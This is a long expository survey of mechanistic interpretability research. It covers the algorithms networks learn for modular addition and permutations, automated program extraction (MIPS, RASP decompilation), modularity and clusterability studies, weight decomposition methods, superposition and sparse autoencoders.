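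*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm behind this task. If one algorithm covers the Clock, the Pizza and the non-circular networks, they differ only in how they implement it, much as two programs can sort a list by the same method in different languages. But predicting how a particular network will fail still requires knowing which version it uses, since only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

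### Two accounts of the same network

The Clock and the Pizza are algorithms of different networks, but researchers also disagree about networks of the same design trained on the same task, which is to combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items, and carrying out two in a row has the same effect as a single permutation. There are 120 permutations of five items and 720 of six. The network receives two permutations and has to name their combination.

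*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotation algorithm to this task. In modular addition, each number corresponds to a rotation, and adding two numbers corresponds to combining their rotations. Permutations can likewise be written as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices and multiplies them.

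Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that the network instead checks a series of yes-or-no conditions. One might be whether the two permutations together move an item from place 1 to place 5. This depends only on where the first permutation sends the item in place 1 and which place's item the second permutation moves to place 5. The answer is yes if these are the same place.

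A single neuron can make this comparison. It adds one number for the first fact and another for the second, each drawn from −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The numbers are matched so that they cancel if the two places are the same, so a total of zero means yes. Since a neuron outputs zero for any negative total, the network also needs a partner neuron with all the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero when the answer is yes, and one of them is active otherwise. With five items there are 25 questions of this type, and their answers together identify the permutation. The set of permutations that share a yes answer to the same question is called a coset. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets of various kinds.

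This pseudocode is concrete, and Stander and colleagues tested its properties with causal experiments. But the earlier paper had also presented its algorithm as the result of reverse-engineering. Stander and colleagues wrote that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations differed, and that even in a setting this simple, it is "incredibly difficult" to do such research and be confident of the conclusions.

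Filan's proposal depends on pseudocode that developers can trust. In this case, two groups of competent researchers examined a network with one hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely, and produced different programs. Some such disagreements might be about wording, since the same calculation can be described in several ways. But the developers of a larger system would have fewer ways to tell, because they wouldn't know in advance what a correct answer looks like.

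### From recurrent networks to Python

All of this decoding was done by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short list of numbers that it updates after each item. Their method, MIPS, takes such a network and produces a Python program in four steps:

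1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and search for the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
2. Tidy up its weights. Stretching or rotating the hidden state changes the weights but need not change the outputs, so MIPS looks for a version in which the weights are simple, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Collect the hidden states that occur on many inputs and check whether they form a few tight clusters, which can stand for bits, or a regular grid, which can stand for whole numbers. The network then reduces to a lookup table.
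4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and put them into a Python loop.

Binary addition shows how this works. The network reads two binary numbers digit by digit, starting with the smallest digits. Ten thousand recorded hidden states fall into just four clusters, so the state holds two bits. MIPS found that one is the output digit and the other is the carry. Its program amounts to this, where s and t are the next two digits:

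output = s XOR t XOR carry
carry = 1 if s + t + carry > 1, otherwise 0

Children learn this method at school, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than those in the test set.

The second step turned out to matter a great deal for readability. For the task of adding up the last five numbers in a list, the full method produced a program that stores five numbers, shifts them along by one each time, and adds them up. Without the tidying, the program was equally correct, but its variables started at values such as 198 and 483, and one of its lines was

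next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

A reader would not guess from this that the program adds five numbers. It is a small piece of spaghetti code, but a change of variables alone would make it readable. This supports Olah's view that a reader has to find the right variables first.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and asked for a program. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, because they wanted to test extraction rather than learning. Some of the solved tasks are also similar to each other. Six are sums of the last two to seven numbers, and six more return the current number or one from up to five steps back. The test was strict, though, since a task counted as solved only if the program was right every time.

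The failures include some very simple tasks. MIPS could not extract programs for finding the minimum or maximum of a list, finding the most frequent number, checking for balanced brackets, or adding in any base from 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons. Sometimes the hidden states almost formed a grid, but noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases the network stored information in continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find. Better engineering could probably fix the first problem, and Michaud and colleagues note that a person can often see the formula despite the wrong entries. The second is stronger evidence against the idea that networks resemble programs, because it means that a network can solve a discrete task perfectly without using discrete variables.

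MIPS also scales poorly because it labels clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 21 trillion. A larger network would need a more efficient search.

### RASP, a language for transformers

Python suits a recurrent network, which processes its input in a loop. A transformer processes all positions at once, so its algorithm may look awkward in Python even if it is simple. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Attention corresponds to "select", which compares positions and determines which ones to read from, and "aggregate", which collects information from the selected positions. An MLP layer corresponds to elementwise operations, which transform the information at each position separately.

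Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers therefore know which algorithm each compiled network implements, and several groups have tried to recover the original programs from the weights. But these networks were built from existing programs, so recovering those programs doesn't show that a trained network contains one to recover.

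*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decompiling ordinary trained transformers. The method first translates the whole network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, and then removes every unnecessary part of the program.

The translation starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. Each attention head makes a new copy of every existing variable, holding what the head has gathered from earlier positions. The program keeps a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. This separation keeps the variables meaningful, so one might hold "the previous symbol", whereas the residual stream adds everything together. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact, provided the network's normalisation steps, which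 rescale the activations between layers, can be replaced by fixed linear operations.

The program is also enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Every head may compare any variable with any other, and each comparison takes a line, so the number of lines grows with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer network produces 56 lines, and a four-layer network produces 16,201,616. On its own, this result would illustrate Dai's argument well, because the program is exact and every line is a simple operation, but there are far too many interactions for anyone to follow.

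But most of the lines are unnecessary. The second stage attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the program's predictions similar to the network's. It works on groups of lines first, which avoids writing out the full program. Then, where possible, it replaces the remaining matrices and functions with primitives from a library, such as "select the position just before this one" or "select positions with the same symbol". Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

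The 56-line program and the 16-million-line program came from networks trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The first line averages all the symbols so far to get each symbol's share, the second uses the shares as scores, and the third converts the scores into a prediction. The size of the first translation was a poor guide to the difficulty of the final program.

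Other programs were nearly as simple. The program for copying a string with no repeated symbols records the symbol before each position, then finds the position whose previous symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. The sorting program finds the smallest number larger than the current one. The program for checking brackets nested up to four deep compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. It allows a closing bracket only if some brackets are still open, and allows the string to end only if the shares are equal.

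### Generalisation and readability

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work on some networks and not others, because earlier theoretical work had conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If so, the networks that generalise to longer inputs should be the ones that contain short programs. The team trained small networks of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best, and sometimes others for comparison.

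| Type of task | Networks that generalised | Decompiled | Networks that didn't generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The table counts the best network for each task. The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalised were copying strings with many repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even or odd). For the formal languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next under a set of rules, such as those for nested brackets.

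The link between generalising and being decompiled is weaker when the same network is trained repeatedly from different random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks this way for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, all ten networks generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised, but the method decompiled two. On the counting task, only one network generalised, and it was the only one decompiled. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, all ten networks gave the same program, even though the pruned connections differed in seven ways, because different heads can perform the same operation.

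A network that fails on long inputs may produce erratic outputs there, which no short program could be expected to match. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on longer ones. They required the programs to match the networks only on the short inputs, and three of the six could then be decompiled.

The last three are probably the best evidence for Dai in these experiments. They performed their tasks almost perfectly, and short programs exist for those tasks, but the method found nothing readable in the networks. They may still contain short programs that the method can't find, for example because they rely on the normalisation steps that it has to replace. The same may be true of some of the networks that generalised on the five formal languages but could not be decompiled. The method worked for brackets nested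 up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, and it would be strange if only depth 3 required a tangled algorithm.

Readability also depends on whether the architecture suits the task. MIPS extracted short programs for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks, while the transformers trained on those tasks did not generalise and could not be decompiled. The task formats differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a recurrent network can easily store a running total in its hidden state, whereas a transformer has to compute the answer another way.

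The extracted programs are also only partly readable. The library supplied primitives for 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the final projections and 19% of the elementwise operations. A person had to work out what the rest meant from charts of their inputs and outputs. This was usually manageable with networks this small, because the rows and columns of the charts stood for symbols or positions rather than unnamed neurons.

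### From formal tasks to language

Each of these networks learned a task with a short exact algorithm, and the researchers could recognise it because they already had the tools to describe it: trigonometry, group theory, binary logic, or a programming language designed for transformers. The Pizza algorithm is a partial exception, since nobody had described it before, but it is still ordinary geometry. These cases hardly test Shah's worry that people would lack the concepts to understand advanced systems.

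The experiments also do little to test Dai's claim about interactions. A network that only sorts lists has little to keep separate, and it can't interfere with a different network that only counts brackets. The experiments do show that end-to-end training sometimes produces a clean algorithm but often doesn't, and that an exact translation with millions of lines may be reducible to three.

Much of what a language model needs has no short algorithm. A model can follow a rule to repeat a name that appeared earlier in the text, but it has to store the capital of Mongolia because no rule will produce it. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They find it more plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks.

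At least one such program seems to carry over to real language models. Its two steps for copying a string, noting the previous symbol and then looking for a match, are the same as those of the induction head, a mechanism other researchers have found in these models. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, an induction head allows the model to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Nobody designed this mechanism, and it can be written in a few lines. But Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a language model, and it currently applies to an older transformer design that represents positions differently from most modern ones.

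## Do trained networks divide into modules by themselves?

Researchers use the word "module" in two senses. A structural module is a group of parts with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part that does one job. A network can have either without the other, since the units that do one job may be scattered across several structural modules, and one structural module may do many jobs. Filan's pseudocode needs modules in both senses, because each primitive must have a job that a person can name and only simple links to the rest of the network.

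### Clusters of neurons

A few years after his proposal, Filan looked for structural modules in image classifiers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. The weight of an edge is the size of the connection's weight, ignoring its sign. A standard algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, and they scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

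n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving cluster i) / (total weight of cluster i)

A cluster's total weight is the sum, over its neurons, of the weights of all the edges attached to each neuron. Suppose two clusters each have a total weight of 10. If the edges between them have a combined weight of 1, the n-cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. If the combined weight is 5, the n-cut is 5/10 + 5/10 = 1.0. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads out of it, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

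A network might get a low score only because it has a few large weights and many small ones. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The table shows some of the results. The digit networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Pruning set 90% of their weights to zero, and dropout switched off random neurons during training. The last three networks in the table are classifiers trained on ImageNet.

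| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Share of weight leaving a cluster | Same share in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Digits, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

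All six ImageNet classifiers in the study had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the differences are small. In VGG-16, about two thirds of a typical cluster's weight still leads out of it, which is far from Simon's building with its well-insulated rooms. Inception-V3 has a much lower n-cut, but so do its shuffled copies, so training added very little. Filan and colleagues attribute the low score to the network's architecture, which people designed with separate branches.

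Small convolutional networks did worse and were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized one trained on CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled pictures, was reliably more clusterable than its copies only with both dropout and pruning. Penalizing the total size of the weights made networks less clusterable, although a similar penalty on connections had made Clune and colleagues' evolved networks modular. Pruned digit networks trained with the weight penalty had an n-cut of 10.06, against 2.72 for their shuffled copies.

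Filan and colleagues also tested where the clusters come from by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and did not become more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels and became more clusterable, about as much as the pruned digit networks. Clusters therefore develop when a network learns something. But random labels have no sub-tasks for modules to perform, so this much clustering can appear in a network with no sensible division of labour.

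Some tasks seemed to encourage a useful division. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. Its n-cut was 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffled copies. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. A network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines could have used separate parts for the two kinds of picture, but its n-cut was no lower than when training on the lines alone.

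They had more success when they encouraged clusters. Before training, they assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups at random, strengthened the connections within groups, and weakened those between them. After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with essentially the same accuracy. The change was easy to make, but it had much less effect in convolutional networks.

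A predecessor of this study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), treated "modularity" and "clusterability" as the same thing. The 2021 study concluded more cautiously that its results give hope that networks are modular in some sense.

### Do the clusters have jobs?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They divided each cluster by layer, switched off the neurons in one layer's part, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer. For each group, they also generated an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible, since one image can strongly excite a whole group only if its neurons respond to related things.

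More clusters were unusually important than expected by chance. The typical cluster mattered more than a random group of neurons in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. In most of the networks, the generated images excited the clusters more than random groups, which suggests that neurons in a cluster often respond to related features. This is less surprising for the clusters that Hod and colleagues formed from neurons with correlated activations, because neurons that are active together should be easy to excite together.

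Hod and colleagues found almost no clusters specialized for particular image classes. Removing a cluster often affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. This doesn't rule out functional modules, since a detector for fur or curved edges would serve many classes. But the tests don't identify what any cluster does or how it relates to the others. Hod and colleagues recommend the tests as a way to find groups worth studying, which falls far short of providing a list of primitives.

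### Subnetworks made of weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued against grouping neurons in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, with the neurons carrying different signals at different times. They therefore chose a job and looked for the weights that do it. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The training rewarded masks that preserved performance on the chosen job and penalised them for every weight they kept. The researchers then inverted the mask to see what the network could do without those weights.

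Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the networks had partly separated them. The separation was cleaner in an ordinary layered network than in a recurrent one. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and set the input to request the other, the layered network tended to carry out the operation it still had, while the recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers.

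Next they tested whether a network reuses a part when it has to do the same job twice. The network received four numbers and had to calculate a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice, but the networks learned a separate routine for each sum. With only the weights for a + b, the layered network got every a + b right but only 1% of c + d, no better than guessing. Without those weights, it still got 94% of c + d right, but only 20% of a + b. The split between the two sums was almost perfect in the recurrent network.

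This is awkward for Filan, who wanted his tools to expose repetition. If both copies use the same algorithm, someone who has decoded one might quickly recognise the other. But they might use different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues found in networks that learned modular addition. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks duplicate parts because reusing a part requires bringing each pair of numbers to the same place in the same format, while weights that move information usually also transform it.

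Csordás and colleagues found something closer to spaghetti code in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They first trained the networks on every type of command, so each network could do the full task. They then learned masks on a subset that contained examples of every rule but in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump", and the team concluded that the networks had weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. The penalty for keeping weights may exaggerate this, because a mask can drop part of a general rule if the subset allows a shortcut. But the result held for both a recurrent network and a transformer, and the team saw similar failures on a set of school mathematics problems.

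### Subroutines

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used a similar method to test whether networks break a task into subroutines. In one task, a network is given four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to find the picture that breaks this rule. The network could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or a single detector for both together.

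Lepori and colleagues searched each trained network for a small subnetwork that could judge "inside" but not "touching", then removed it to see whether the network could still judge "touching". If the two judgements were entangled, removing the subnetwork should have damaged both equally. They repeated this with other pairs of properties, three image networks, and a small language model that had to find sentences with agreement errors, such as a singular subject with a plural verb.

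Many of the networks had separate subnetworks for the subroutines, though most did not divide the task perfectly. Lepori and colleagues trained the image networks without weight decay or dropout, so the division did not require a penalty like the one that helped with modular addition. In the language models, training on general text before the task made the division more consistent. This is encouraging for Filan, because developers also train large models on general text.

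The two studies are compatible. Both found that networks often use different weights for different jobs, and Csordás and colleagues also found that networks don't reliably use the same weights for the same job. Neither study shows that a person could discover the jobs, since the researchers chose each one in advance and then looked for its weights. The tasks also had only two or three obvious parts, so the results provide little evidence about Dai's worry that there would be too many modules.

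### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) is more pessimistic about gradient descent. It compares two networks that draw the same image, one evolved by people choosing which variants to keep and the other trained by gradient descent. The paper calls the trained network's internal representation "fractured" and "entangled". A fractured representation splits up information that belongs together, so the network has several redundant versions of it. An entangled one lets behaviours that should be independent influence each other.

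A network can have one of these faults without the other. The network with two addition routines was fractured, but the routines barely affected each other. A fractured network takes longer to read because the same thing appears in several places. Dai's concern is entanglement, which may make it impossible to divide a network among readers.

The comparison supports Clune and colleagues' finding that networks can perform equally well and be organised very differently. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the networks differed both in how they were optimised and in what they were optimised for. People who choose between pictures can change their minds about what they want, and changing goals produced modules in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, whereas gradient descent had one fixed target. A network that only has to reproduce a single image also gains nothing from being able to change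 one part of the image separately, but a language model has to handle the same words in many combinations. The paper extends its claim to deep learning in general as a hypothesis, and Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't hold equally for every network.

### Splitting the weights

All of these methods need someone to choose in advance either the units to group or the job to look for. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid both choices by splitting a network's weights into a sum of simple pieces, few of which are needed for any one input. Braun and colleagues published an early version in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues published one that needed less compute later that year. These versions recovered known mechanisms from toy models, including some that did not line up with individual neurons or layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach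 to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a new version, called VPD, to a whole language model.

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ measures how far the incoming activations point in direction v and writes that amount in direction u. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters if the network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

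Many different sums give the same matrix. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix that passes both of its inputs through unchanged could consist of one piece for each input. It could equally consist of one piece for their sum and one for their difference. Both descriptions are exact, so VPD needs a way to choose between them:

1. A second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of text.
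2. VPD multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
3. VPD runs the language model with the altered weights and measures how far its predictions move from the original ones.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the importances to reduce the total of five penalties, and repeats.

The penalties are for:

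- changes in the predictions when VPD picks the multipliers at random
- changes in the predictions when an adversary picks the multipliers that do the most damage
- the importances, so that each token needs few pieces
- pieces that are important very often
- the size of Δ

VPD uses an adversary because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unimportant pieces together might count both as unimportant, even though removing only one would change the prediction. VPD requires the predictions to hold under every combination of changes to the unimportant pieces. Since it can't try them all, the adversary searches for the combination that changes the predictions most.

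The penalty on frequent use discourages one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. For a piece that is fully important n times, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A piece that does two jobs, each coming up 100 times, has n = 200 and a penalty of about 1,530. Two separate pieces would have a combined penalty of about 1,332, or 666 each, so VPD favours splitting the jobs between two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of pieces with two jobs in some decompositions.

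### What the pieces recovered

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 9,972 pieces that the model uses. On average, it needed 205 of them, or 2.1%, to process a token. The pieces tended to matter for recognisable kinds of text. One in an attention layer responds to some forms of verbs like "is" and works with another to detect phrases such as "it is". Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so treating each head as a module would put the boundaries in the wrong place. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited pieces by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions, which suggests that they understood at least that part of the model.

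The pieces reproduce the model only roughly when most of them are switched off. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. With all the pieces and only Δ removed, it was 2.72. With only the pieces that had some importance for each token, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the 205 pieces per token leave out much of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

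The adversary found a more serious gap. After it had searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, the predictions differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps they differed by 25.3. The adversary could only change pieces that VPD had marked as unimportant for the token in question, so pieces that hardly matter separately can matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable. That seems reasonable, since ordinary use may never produce these combinations, but the attacks still show that the pieces are independent only within limits.

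VPD also doesn't test from scratch whether a network is modular, because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. This assumption could have failed visibly. If the model were thoroughly tangled, the decomposition would have needed most of its pieces for every token or reproduced the model's predictions very badly. The result for this small model falls between fully modular and thoroughly tangled. Even naming every piece would not settle how they interact, because ten thousand pieces form about 50 million pairs.

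### Sparse weight decomposition

VPD looks for pieces that the model uses rarely, and so for modules in the functional sense. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead look for pieces with few connections. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. SWD limits the number of nonzero weights and adjusts their values so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations. It doesn't train a second network to identify which units matter, so it needs less than 1% as much data as the methods Yan and colleagues compared it with. One variant uses no data.

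Yan and colleagues tried SWD on single matrices from models of increasing size, up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. For simple tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, they ranked the units by their effect on the answer and counted how many connections they had to keep to preserve the behaviour. SWD needed fewer than a version of VPD did. Part of this advantage is by design, because SWD minimises connections and VPD doesn't. But they also split a matrix exactly, into units without zeros, and those units needed more connections than SWD's, so the benefit doesn't come merely from splitting the matrix.

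GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, is the largest model in which Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and MLP matrix. Small errors in its 48 matrices added up, and the prediction error was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights without adding connections reduced it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained from the start with equally few weights. After retraining, the units describe a modified network, which Filan would accept only if it performs about as well as the original.

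Some of the units seem readable. Yan and colleagues looked at six of the most influential units in a task about which number is greater. Based on the texts that activated these units, they judged that four had to do with numbers, quantities or measurements. These labels are only hypotheses, based on 20 passages per unit.

Yan and colleagues also measured how the units interact. The outputs of units in the same matrix add up, but the total often goes into a neuron, which is not additive, so the effect of one unit can depend on the others. Suppose a neuron outputs the total it receives, or zero if the total is negative. If one unit sends it 2 and another sends −3, removing the first unit changes nothing, because the neuron outputs zero either way. If the other unit sends nothing, removing the first changes the output from 2 to 0. They found broad interactions of this kind among the units that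 feed into GPT-2's neurons, and they caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

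## Can people say what the smallest parts of a large model do?

Neurons are the natural place to look for a network's variables, because the network already computes with them and nobody has to fit a second model to find them. Olah's point about thresholding also gives some reason to expect each neuron to represent one feature. But for several years, most researchers in the field thought the neurons of large models were unreadable. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars.

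In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the interpretation that became standard, which is that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

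When this neuron feeds into a later one, a reader can't tell from that connection whether the later one detects whiskers or headlights. She has to study the later neuron's other inputs, which may be mixtures too.

### Five features in two numbers

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

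h = Wx
x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

In one case there were five features and h held only two numbers. When several features were usually present at once, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it represented all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The five features are dog, apple, heart, car and poem, in order around the pentagon, with neighbouring arrows 72° apart. If only the dog is present, h lies along the dog arrow, and the network computes how far h points along each of the five. The result is 1 for dog, cos 72° = 0.31 for apple and poem, and cos 144° = −0.81 for heart and car. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and replacing negative values with zero leaves only dog, at 0.69. Longer arrows would bring that up to 1.

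The method fails when a dog and a heart are both present. Their arrows partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the apple between them gets 0.31 from each, or 0.62 in total. After the subtraction, only the apple is left. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses the same mix-up to explain the risk of packing concepts this way.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one case in a thousand, and only half of the possible pairs cause confusion. At 50%, two or more occur together in 81% of cases. Most things are absent from most sentences, so a language model could gain a lot from overlapping its features, although neither of the two stored numbers would then mean anything by itself.

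*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features, a and b, by holding a + b and a − b. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. A change of variables would clean this up completely, as it did for the program that Michaud and colleagues' method extracted for adding five numbers. With five features in two neurons, no such change of variables exists, and a reader needs more variables than the network has neurons.

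### Explaining neurons by machine

Early attempts to label the neurons of language models went badly, and superposition seemed to explain why. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. For each neuron, the team gave GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and GPT-4 proposed a short description of what the neuron responds to. Using the description but not the activations, GPT-4 then predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of other passages. The team scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

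Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had descriptions that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The test was demanding because a description had to predict how strongly a neuron fires as well as identify what it responds to.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result that year with a human rater and a much smaller model of one layer and 512 neurons. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A different kind of unit scored far higher in the same study.

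### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is a list of activations, such as a token's residual stream, the autoencoder calculates

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f has many more entries than x. Each entry fᵢ states how strongly feature i is present, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

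|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of features. Researchers also have to control the length of the columns, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the second penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every column long. When λ is zero, using many features adds no penalty, and when λ is very high, the total penalty is lowest if no features are used. With a suitable λ between these extremes and enough examples, an autoencoder trained on the pentagon network should recover the five arrows.

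In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median feature scored 12 out of 14. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the team fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code, flattery and deception. That July, Olah wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important problem in mechanistic interpretability, but there had been "very significant progress" since.

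One problem is that the reconstructions leave out a lot. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but even small errors can make a language model much worse. In a forum comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's version typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Following features from layer to layer takes several autoencoders, and their errors may add up. Autoencoders have changed since then, so the numbers may be out of date, but a reader still can't inspect whatever the reconstructions leave out. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has worried that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

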